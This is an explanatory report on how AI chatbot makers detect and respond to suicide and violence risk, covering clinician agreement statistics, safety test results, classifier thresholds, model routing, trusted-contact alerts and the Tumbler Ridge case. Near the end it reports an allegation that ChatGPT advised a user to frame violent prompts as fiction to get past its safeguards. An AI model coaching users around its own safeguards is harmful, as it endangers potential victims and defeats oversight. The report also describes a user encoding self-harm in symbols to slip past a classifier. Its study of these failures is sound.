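Clinicians who rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. Such percentages can be high partly by chance, because two people who approve most replies will often agree.

Statisticians use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement that would occur by chance. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

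At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa depends on how often each clinician approves replies. If two clinicians each approve 60%, by chance they would both approve a reply 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both reject it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), for 52% chance agreement. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.46. If they each approve 80%, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to about 0.19. The table shows both cases for 100 replies.

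| | Each clinician approves 60 | Each clinician approves 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 47 | 67 |
| Both reject | 27 | 7 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The overall agreement is the same in both columns, but the clinicians in the second column agree much less about which replies are bad. Each rejects 20 replies, and they have only seven in common. A developer trying to train the model to avoid bad replies would get very different instructions depending on which clinician it asked.

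OpenAI did not publish a kappa or the share of replies its clinicians approved. On a commonly used scale, "fair" agreement means a kappa of about 0.21 to 0.40. If OpenAI used the term that way, and if two clinicians agreed on 74% of replies and approved the same share, each approved between 68% and 79%. That approval rate would be closer to the second column than the first.

This disagreement limits what a 91% compliance score can mean. Suppose the automated grader copied one clinician perfectly. By the figures in the second column, another clinician would reject 13 of the 80 replies that the first one passed, or about one in six. Out of every 100 replies, 91 passed OpenAI's suicide test, and at the same rate the other clinician would reject about 15 of those. The real number could be higher or lower, because the clinicians and the grader may have assessed different conversations. The 91%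 is the share of replies that meet OpenAI's standard, and a clinician chosen at random might well approve a different share.

The improvement from 77% to 91% is better supported than the 91% figure itself. The same grader scored both models, and with more than 1,000 conversations, the margin of error from sampling is only about two percentage points. The clinicians' ratings also showed an improvement.

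More raters would help with careless or borderline judgements, but not with differences of principle. The clinicians behind the open letter cited by the Raines want a fixed message of a kind that counts as a violation under OpenAI's Model Spec, and the two sides could still disagree after rating many more replies. When clinicians are divided like this, OpenAI's staff have to choose which view goes into the taxonomy, so the company keeps a good deal of discretion even with clinicians involved.

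### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic published test results for its Claude 4.5 models in December 2025. It ran the tests without Claude's system prompt to see what the models had learned in training.

| Test of replies about suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Whole conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
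| Taking over a troubled conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The percentages are the share of appropriate replies or, in the second row, of scenarios that the model handled appropriately. The models' scores on the single-message test are close, so that row alone would make Opus 4.1 look nearly as safe as its successors, but it handled little more than half of the whole conversations well. In those conversations, Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much.

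For the third test, Anthropic used real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which people had shared through Claude's feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor. The new model continues each conversation as if it had written those replies and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. Opus 4.5 still responded appropriately 91% of the time. In the similar test for sycophancy, it corrected course only 10% of the time. The tests selected conversations differently, but the large gap suggests that Opus 4.5 recovered much better when the danger was obvious than when the earlier replies had merely been too agreeable.

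Anthropic's single-message tests also include harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of the harmless requests. Anthropic did not give a score for the ambiguous ones, which would include the man's remark.

Claude models grade many of these replies, with human reviewers as a further check. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't report in its post how often clinicians agreed, so readers can't tell whether two clinicians would agree on which replies were "appropriate". OpenAI's numbers look lower, but it discloses more about their weaknesses.

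Newer models have not always done better. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these and some child safety problems by changing the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai. A business that built an app on Fable 5 would have had to write similar instructions itself.

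In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 performed about as well on user well-being as Opus 4.8. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the results of its safety tests, which cover more than self-harm, as mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and the system prompt on claude.ai again improved its behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these setbacks. They also suggest that the system prompt is a necessary part of how Claude responds to people in crisis.

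### The March 2026 workshop

In all these tests, each company measured itself against a standard it had written. People from several of the companies discussed this problem at a Partnership on AI workshop at OpenAI's New York offices on 5 and 6 March 2026. More than 50 people attended. Saltz and Leibowicz thank OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, the APA and Crisis Text Line, among others, as well as people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They do not thank Google or xAI by name.

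Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* lists some of the questions discussed. Should a chatbot take the initiative to continue a conversation with someone in crisis? Should it do more than link to a crisis line? How can a company tell whether a change to its model or product has worked?

Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to a person or organisation without consent. This probably made it easier for company staff to talk about failures, but it also means the public can't find out which company admitted what, or whether any promised to change.

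Participants broadly agreed that it is "insufficient" for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. They wanted shared benchmarks as a near-term priority, and common best practices for what a chatbot should do before, during and after a crisis. They also discussed having a trusted third party store sensitive conversations so that researchers could study them without depending on any one company. Partnership on AI planned a standing advisory group to continue the work.

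Three months later, the workshop had produced a clearer description of the problem but no common standard. In its June follow-up, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, Partnership on AI sorted the companies' current responses into six types. It still listed basic questions as unresolved, including how to evaluate "outcomes that actually matter" and how to apply guidance written for human clinicians to a chatbot. It wrote that the infrastructure for coordinated action "does not yet exist". *Partnership on AI Welcomes Eight New Partners Advancing Mental Health and Well-being* (Sosa, 2026) announced an expansion of the partnership in October.

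The people writing a shared benchmark would face the same disagreements that OpenAI's clinicians had. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a reply that only gives a helpline number should pass. But they could publish that decision along with the clinicians' objections, and every company would then have to meet the same standard instead of one it wrote itself.

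## When the system detects risk and points to help

Besides training the model to reply well, a company can show a helpline notice, switch the user to a different model, or keep a note of the danger for later conversations. Each of these measures depends on a threshold that somebody has to set.

### Two routes to a referral

The model can put a crisis referral in its own reply, as OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do. The company has also expanded access to one-click hotlines.

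The other route is a classifier that scores the conversation and makes the app show a notice when the score is high enough. Anthropic's classifier on Claude.ai looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's published protocol, it also looks for users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, so people who are not in crisis themselves could also see the crisis banner.

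These wider triggers make sense because some people present their own situation as a story or a friend's problem, and because helplines also advise people who are worried about someone else. But they also mean that many users see the banner when they don't need it. Anthropic tells users that their account won't be affected whether or not they use the resources.

The chatbot Pi replies to the user and refers them to help in the same message, so the user doesn't get a separate notice that may not match the reply. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), when the company detects suicidal content, Pi itself acknowledges the user's distress and directs them to local resources.

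The best evidence of how often separate routes disagree comes from Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support app. Ash's conversational model can give crisis resources in its replies, while a separate classifier reads the user's messages and controls a safety banner. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations that users had agreed to share for research. They had another language model judge each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that this model had flagged but Ash's classifier had not.

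| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Of those, given crisis resources by Ash's model | 42 | 35 |

The classifier missed 80 genuine cases, but the model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury. In one, Ash got the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no hotline. The clinicians did not review the 456 conversations the classifier detected. If all of those were genuine, the classifier missed about 15% of the genuine cases the judge had flagged, and more if some were not.

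One user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the message, but the model applied the meanings the user had given the symbols earlier and gave crisis resources. Conversely, if someone mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago, the banner may appear while the model carries on with the conversation, which may well be the right reply.

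These results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, because Slingshot AI trained Ash's model on psychotherapy data. Slingshot also employs four of the six researchers. The audit depended on the judge finding the right conversations, so clinicians checked for missed cases by reading 600 conversations chosen at random. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given resources in all six. That is reassuring, but six cases are too few to rule out a true success rate as low as 54%.

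Anthropic has published results for Claude's replies but not for its banner, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the banner fails to appear, and it could be often. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page from the maker of a wellbeing app, mentions a published test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 invented cases of suicidal thinking.

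### Switching to another model

A banner leaves the chatbot's reply unchanged, but in September 2025 OpenAI began changing which model writes the reply. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said it would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model when it detected signs of "acute distress". Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

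Users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models before OpenAI told them. lex-au, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September, when users found that some of their prompts were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley confirmed the switching the next day. In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he said that the safety router works on one message at a time, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model "when asked". Users who did not ask could be talking to a different model without knowing it.

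The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented routing as a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley applied it to any conversation that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". A more careful model may help someone in acute distress a lot, but this much lower threshold also covers people describing an ordinary break-up, who may only lose the model they were paying for. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users were angry about the routing.

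On 3 October, OpenAI began sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model without the long reasoning step. According to its *Model Release Notes*, this model handled signs of distress "just as well" as the reasoning model. So within about a month, OpenAI had dropped its original reason for routing, the extra thinking time. It retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026 and did not say in its release notes over the next six months which model had taken over this role.

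OpenAI has not published separate results for the router. The company estimates that poor replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%, but that figure covers the retrained model and other new safeguards together. It doesn't show how often the router switched models, how many of the affected users were in distress, or whether they got better replies as a result.

### Carrying warning signs forward

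A detector that checks only one message or one conversation at a time can miss a danger that shows only across several. The man with the job applications might write something much darker one night, then open a new chat the next day and ask a question that looks harmless.

Common Sense Media (2026) found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat with Claude could open a new one and still receive detailed information about harmful substances.

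OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, are meant to close this gap in ChatGPT. These notes do not alert anyone or show the user a helpline. They give the model that writes the next reply a reason to be careful, so that it might withhold a detail or ask how the person is doing. For the notes and its training on warning signs within a single conversation, OpenAI reported these improvements in the rate of safe replies on difficult internal tests:

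| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not give the rates before and after the change. If the 50% is a relative improvement, ChatGPT might have gone from 40 safe replies in 100 to 60, which would still leave 40 that were not safe.

OpenAI also scored the notes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note wrongly records that a user has made a suicide plan, ChatGPT may treat the user's ordinary questions in later conversations as signs of risk until the note expires. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether users can read or correct the notes.

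It also tested ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. That suggests the notes rarely make everyday replies worse. But they cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help ChatGPT detect a delusion that develops over several weeks.

### Why the threshold is a value choice

The lower a classifier's threshold for flagging a message, the more people in danger it identifies and the more harmless messages it flags.

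Suppose users send a million messages and 0.05% of them, or 500, show signs of suicide risk, which is the share OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. The accuracy figures below are assumptions, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish theirs.

| Setting (assumed accuracy) | Risky messages caught | Risky messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
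| Loose: catches 90%, flags 0.5% of harmless messages | 450 | 50 | about 5,000 | 8% |
| Strict: catches 60%, flags 0.05% of harmless messages | 300 | 200 | about 500 | 38% |

The loose setting catches 150 more risky messages than the strict one but adds about 4,500 false alarms, or 30 for each extra message caught. It is better only if missing one risky message is more than 30 times as bad as one false alarm. That depends on how much one cares about each kind of harm, so no test can settle it.

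The right threshold for flagging a conversation also depends on what happens after a flag. A loose threshold is easy to defend when a flag only displays a helpline banner, because showing one suicidal person a helpline is worth thirty unnecessary banners. It is harder to defend when a flag replaces the model the user chose, and much harder when each flag leads to a call to someone's family. A company that used a single threshold for all three would almost certainly set it wrong for at least one.

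Figures from published research can look far better than either row of the table. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an experimental support chatbot that started a crisis response in 80.7% of high-risk cases and 3.05% of normal ones. Its crisis responses were correct 96% of the time. For all three figures to hold, the test must have included about as many high-risk cases as normal ones. If 500 of a million messages were risky, the same error rates would produce about 400 correct flags and 30,500 false ones, so only about 1.3% of the flags would be correct. The real share might be higher, because most messages to a general chatbot are about things like homework or code, which should be easier to rule out than conversations about emotional problems.

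Better detectors can reduce both kinds of error at once. In Ash's two-stage classifier, a quick model flags anything possibly relevant and a slower language model checks the flags. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested a similar design at Microsoft. Their system looks for risky behaviour by the chatbot, such as claiming to have emotions, rather than for users in danger, but it has to balance the same two errors. A simple classifier alone caught 74% of cases on average, and 76% of its flags were correct. Adding a language model to check the flags raised those figures to 76% and 86%.

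The second stage cannot recover cases the first stage missed, so Akpinar and colleagues set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cases. Setting that target meant judging how many misses to accept. They also acknowledge that the choice of which behaviours to monitor is "partly empirical and partly normative". For a crisis classifier, the equivalent choice is whether a short story about suicide or a remark about being a burden should count as a sign of risk.

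### What each mistake costs

When a chatbot misses a message that signals risk, somebody in danger is not offered help. This may do more harm than a similar miss in a clinic, because there may be no relative or doctor who knows about the danger and can step in. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old, disclosed her suicidal thoughts to an AI chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

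How much a single miss matters also depends on what the other route does. In the Ash audit, most of the classifier's misses barely reduced the chance of a referral, because the model's reply included one. But a banner is less able to make up for a bad reply. Judd and colleagues warn that users may feel dismissed when a model fails to acknowledge the risk factors they have disclosed, and a helpline number above such a reply could easily make that feeling worse.

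One unneeded banner does little harm, and Anthropic's two-hour pause limits how often it repeats in an evening. But a novelist who keeps seeing the banner over months may learn to dismiss it without reading it, even on a night when they need it. Referrals written by the model are harder to ignore because they interrupt the conversation, and some people in crisis have found them frustrating or distressing.

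Unneeded referrals could also burden helplines. Anthropic tells users that they don't have to be "at a breaking point" to call, but that they may have to wait when demand is high. The burden is probably small for now, since few people seem to call the number a chatbot gives them. It would grow if companies made referrals more persuasive without making them more accurate.

The most serious harm from false alarms would be people learning to hide their thoughts, as some patients already do with clinicians. Someone who loses access to their favourite model whenever they mention despair has a reason to stop mentioning it, or to present it as fiction. The evidence that chatbot users react this way is still indirect. Stamatis and colleagues don't explain why the Ash user invented a code, but anyone who wanted to avoid a classifier could do the same. If many people did, lowering the threshold for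 detecting risk could result in fewer people in danger being identified.

Others might leave for another product. Akpinar and colleagues cite earlier findings that blunt measures, such as suppressing harmful content outright, can push users towards less restrictive platforms. If they left, the company would see fewer risky messages and might wrongly conclude that its users were safer.

Detection reduces privacy even when it works. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson points out that a company looking for suicide risk has to analyse a great deal of conversation and draw conclusions about people's mental health. Everyone whose messages go through the classifier loses some privacy, including the vast majority who are in no danger.

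### Who sets and changes the thresholds

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that some ChatGPT replies it should have blocked had reached users. The classifiers involved block replies that go against ChatGPT's safety training; they don't trigger a banner. OpenAI wrote that these failures usually happened "because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that it was "tuning" the classifiers' thresholds.

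If a classifier scores dangerous replies too low, the developer can retrain it to score them properly or lower the score at which replies are blocked. Lowering the threshold is quicker, but it also blocks more harmless replies. OpenAI did not disclose the old or new threshold, how many harmful replies had got through, or who approved the change. It did disclose that it gives minors and logged-out users stronger protection, so it was already weighing missed harmful replies against blocked harmless ones differently for different groups of users.

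Less is known about who makes these choices than about the systems. Anthropic's Safeguards team runs the classifiers. The company says it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but it does not publish the threshold that triggers the banner. OpenAI's clinicians "helped inform" the rules for safety summaries, which leaves the final decision with the company. When OpenAI announced the router, it said it would "iterate on this approach thoughtfully" but did not name anyone responsible for it.

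Practical limits can also change a threshold. In September 2025, the Ash researchers sent clinicians any missed conversation that their judge had flagged at least once in four attempts. The clinicians could not keep up, so by December a conversation needed three flags. In September, the higher threshold would have cut the flagged conversations from 576 to 258 and still included all three failures. The change seems to have done no harm, but it was made because of a shortage of clinicians, not new evidence about risk. This threshold controlled only an audit, but a company with too few reviewers would face the same pressure to raise its threshold for live conversations.

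Instead of a single cut-off, ThroughLine's guide for companies, *Suicidal ideation & self harm detection in conversational AI*, recommends four levels of risk, each matched to a response. A veiled remark might lead to a gentle question, and a stated plan to a prominent helpline notice. This suits a person like the man with the job applications better than a choice between a banner and nothing. It also gives the company three boundaries to set instead of one, and the lower ones are the hardest to test. When OpenAI released a set of test conversations in September 2026, it noted in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* that most evaluations had focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about milder distress.

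State legislators have mostly left companies to decide when a user has expressed a suicidal thought. Hanson counts nearly a dozen US states with recent laws that require companion chatbots to detect such thoughts and refer users to help, and several of these laws require "evidence-based methods". Detection is difficult when the wording is ambiguous. In one test Hanson describes, someone wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

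## When a person outside the conversation is told

An adult who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts can normally expect that nobody else will find out. OpenAI makes exceptions for teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's, adults who have named a contact in advance, and users who seem about to hurt someone else. Each exception has its own threshold for alerting someone. Mistakes matter more than they do with a helpline banner, because a false alarm can bring a police officer to someone's door and a missed case can leave a family unaware of the danger.

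### Who finds out, and at what point

The table shows OpenAI's rules as of late 2026.

| Who finds out | What has to happen first | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewers | Software flags possible violence, a serious concern about a linked teenager, or a serious suicide concern about an adult with a trusted contact | The flagged conversation and its context |
| A linked parent | Reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or OpenAI closes the account over violence | The type of concern, without a transcript |
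| A trusted contact | Reviewers decide that an adult's conversation may indicate a serious risk of suicide | That suicide came up, without a transcript |
| The police | OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI does not specify this in its public account |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a case reaches the police. Software flags an account, then a trained reviewer reads the conversation and looks at the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on a violation or pass it on. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user, who can appeal.

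For some users, having a stranger at OpenAI read their messages is already a breach of privacy. When the company disclosed in August 2025 that staff might review flagged chats, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* described the company as "apparently always reading" in doubtful cases. Users who had treated ChatGPT as a diary had reason to be surprised, although software does most of the reading and people see only what it flags.

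### Harm to others and harm to oneself

In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

A better justification for the distinction than privacy is that a potential victim has not agreed to any risk and usually doesn't know about it, whereas a suicidal person may still accept help if asked. The police are also a poor first response to many suicidal people. Privacy alone can't justify the distinction, because people write threats against others in the same private setting. The rule gives a suicidal adult more secrecy with ChatGPT than with a therapist, who can break confidentiality in an emergency.

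For adults, OpenAI still seems to distinguish between harm to others and self-harm. In its April 2026 account, it described notifying the police only about harm to others. For self-harm, it described providing crisis resources, encouraging users to contact professionals or loved ones, and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help.

OpenAI began to reconsider within weeks for teenagers. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* called the idea of notifying authorities about suicidal minors a "dramatic departure" from the company's stance on privacy, and reported that critics doubted whether OpenAI could accurately identify and locate them. OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life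 and could not reach a parent. It is unclear whether that process is now in use. OpenAI's current help page for parents tells them to call emergency services themselves and does not mention OpenAI doing so.

Other companies, including Anthropic and Inflection AI, mostly point people to help and leave them to decide whether to tell someone. A friend can prompt a human assessment through Anthropic's procedures for reported suicide risks, but only if the friend already knows something is wrong, whereas OpenAI's alerts can reach a relative who suspects nothing.

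### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. When its systems detect that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the situation and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms, writing that it was "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Bitdefender reported that OpenAI would try to reach parents within a few hours and include experts' suggestions for talking with their child.

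The alerts now cover more than self-harm. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also lists behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating, and the closure of a teenager's account over conversations about violence. Reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI sends an alert, but the company says its review process for account closures may differ.

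OpenAI never gives parents the conversation, even if they ask its support staff for it. This leaves a teenager some privacy and may make it easier for them to keep talking honestly to ChatGPT after an alert. It also means a parent has to start a difficult talk without knowing whether their child mentioned a plan.

The alerts depend on the teenager's cooperation. The parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and either can unlink them at any time. If the teenager unlinks them, the safety alerts stop, but OpenAI tells the parent, which may itself be a useful warning. Critics cited by Bitdefender expect the teenagers at greatest risk to refuse the link. Some may have good reason to refuse, because a parent can be part of the problem. OpenAI's help page does not describe a way to send the alerts to another adult if the teenager is afraid of the linked parent.

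### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a similar safeguard called Trusted Contact. Suppose the man with the job applications had set it up some months before his midnight message. Following the steps in OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, he would have opened ChatGPT's settings, entered his sister's name and email address, and ticked a consent box. OpenAI recommends adding a phone number and talking to the contact first. He could have named only one adult, and he would have needed a personal account, because the feature is not available in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Business or Edu.

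His sister would then receive an invitation explaining the role. If she did not accept within a week, the invitation would expire and he would have no one in that role.

Once she had accepted, OpenAI's automated monitoring would check whether he was talking about suicide in a way that raised a serious safety concern. His remark about everyone having it easier without him would probably not be enough. If he went on to describe a plan, ChatGPT would warn him that OpenAI might notify his sister, encourage him to contact her himself, and suggest ways to begin. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that it will not send a conversation for human review or notify the contact unless the user has been warned.

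A small team of trained reviewers would then read the conversation. OpenAI says it tries to do this in under an hour. If they agreed that the situation might be serious, his sister would get a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It would tell her that he had discussed suicide in a potentially concerning way and ask her to check in. She would not see what he wrote. OpenAI's sample message also tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

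The warning gives him a chance to speak to his sister before the notice reaches her. It also gives him time to remove her as a contact, which he can do whenever he likes. OpenAI does not explain in its help pages whether this would stop a notice already under review.

An hour is fast for a human review but long for someone in immediate danger. His sister might also not see a message sent at one in the morning until she woke up. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service and tells users not to rely on it alone. The feature is more likely to help someone whose crisis lasts for days than someone who acts within minutes.

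### Why few people may use it

A safeguard that people have to set up themselves helps only if they know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked whether ChatGPT was telling people about Trusted Contact four months after its launch. She, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a prompt about it. When a colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account, the app asked her to choose a voice but did not mention a trusted contact.

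When Lim asked about the feature, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode. In typed conversations, the company said, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. OpenAI called adoption "good" but gave no numbers.

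A crisis is a poor time to introduce the feature, because the person has to fill in a form while distressed and nobody can receive an alert until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer it to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she had run, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

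Those people were already in peer support groups and knew how much another person could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant. If someone feels like a burden, a chatbot might not persuade them to involve a friend, so the man with the job applications might be among the least likely to name his sister.

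### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented dispute over an escalation threshold concerns violence against others. Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that about a dozen employees discussed what to do about the logs. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, though OpenAI did ban the account. A company spokeswoman later said the activity had not met OpenAI's bar of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

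On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. After police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened another ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

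On 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives, the company's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June. She described more flexible criteria that allowed a referral even if a user had not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and said mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police.

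O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect violence. Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company's commitments did not go far enough. The Next Web pointed out in April that the changes were voluntary and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats.

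O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the new criteria with experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If the looser rule was in force by then, OpenAI could have used it to re-examine accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might then have referred Van Rootselaar's account to the police before February. Without such a review, those accounts would have been judged only under a rule OpenAI no longer considered adequate. O'Leary did not give the date of the change or mention any review of earlier bans.

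The old rule was badly suited to people who write about violence without giving details. Someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date and place, so requiring those details would keep many dangerous users from being reported. It would also keep many novelists, gamers and angry teenagers who would never hurt anyone from being reported. Whether the managers' decision in June 2025 was reasonable depends partly on how many other accounts looked like this one and how many of those users later did something violent. Nobody can work out either number from the one account that ended in a massacre. It is also impossible to know whether the police would have acted on a report, or whether acting would have prevented the attack.

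The case also shows a weakness in separating self-harm from harm to others. According to a federal judge quoted in CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Van Rootselaar "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A person can be a danger to themselves and to others, and a reviewer who looks only for a planned attack may miss how serious the situation is. OpenAI had no alerts for parents in June 2025. Under its present rules, it would notify a linked parent when it closed a teenager's account over violence, even if it decided not to call the police.

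### The dispute over who overruled the reviewers

OpenAI and the victims' lawyers agree that the company flagged the account, reviewed it and did not refer it. They disagree about who made that decision and why.

In September 2026, people who were at the school during the shooting filed 30 new complaints. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team overruled the investigators, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). That team handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

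Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and denied that political or public relations concerns play any part in these decisions. In the statement NPR published, he did not name the person who made the decision.

In an amended complaint from December, the husband of the educational assistant who died alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice and that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that in a court filing that month, OpenAI denied that Altman was involved and that it had been trying to protect its valuation, public image or a stock market listing. No court has ruled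 on the allegations.

There is less evidence that public relations staff overrode the investigators than that somebody did. The complaint makes its allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand. An honest manager who applied the old threshold strictly could also have decided against a referral. The chat logs can show how specific the threats were, but only internal messages or testimony could establish the motive for the decision.

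OpenAI also defends the chatbot's replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that by OpenAI's count ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs allege that it also advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. If OpenAI's count is right, the system identified more than 1,800 prompts it should not help with. Some may not have concerned violence, but so many refusals to one person would be a good reason for a reviewer to look again. OpenAI's defence of the replies therefore makes it harder to explain why nobody at the company noticed the other account.

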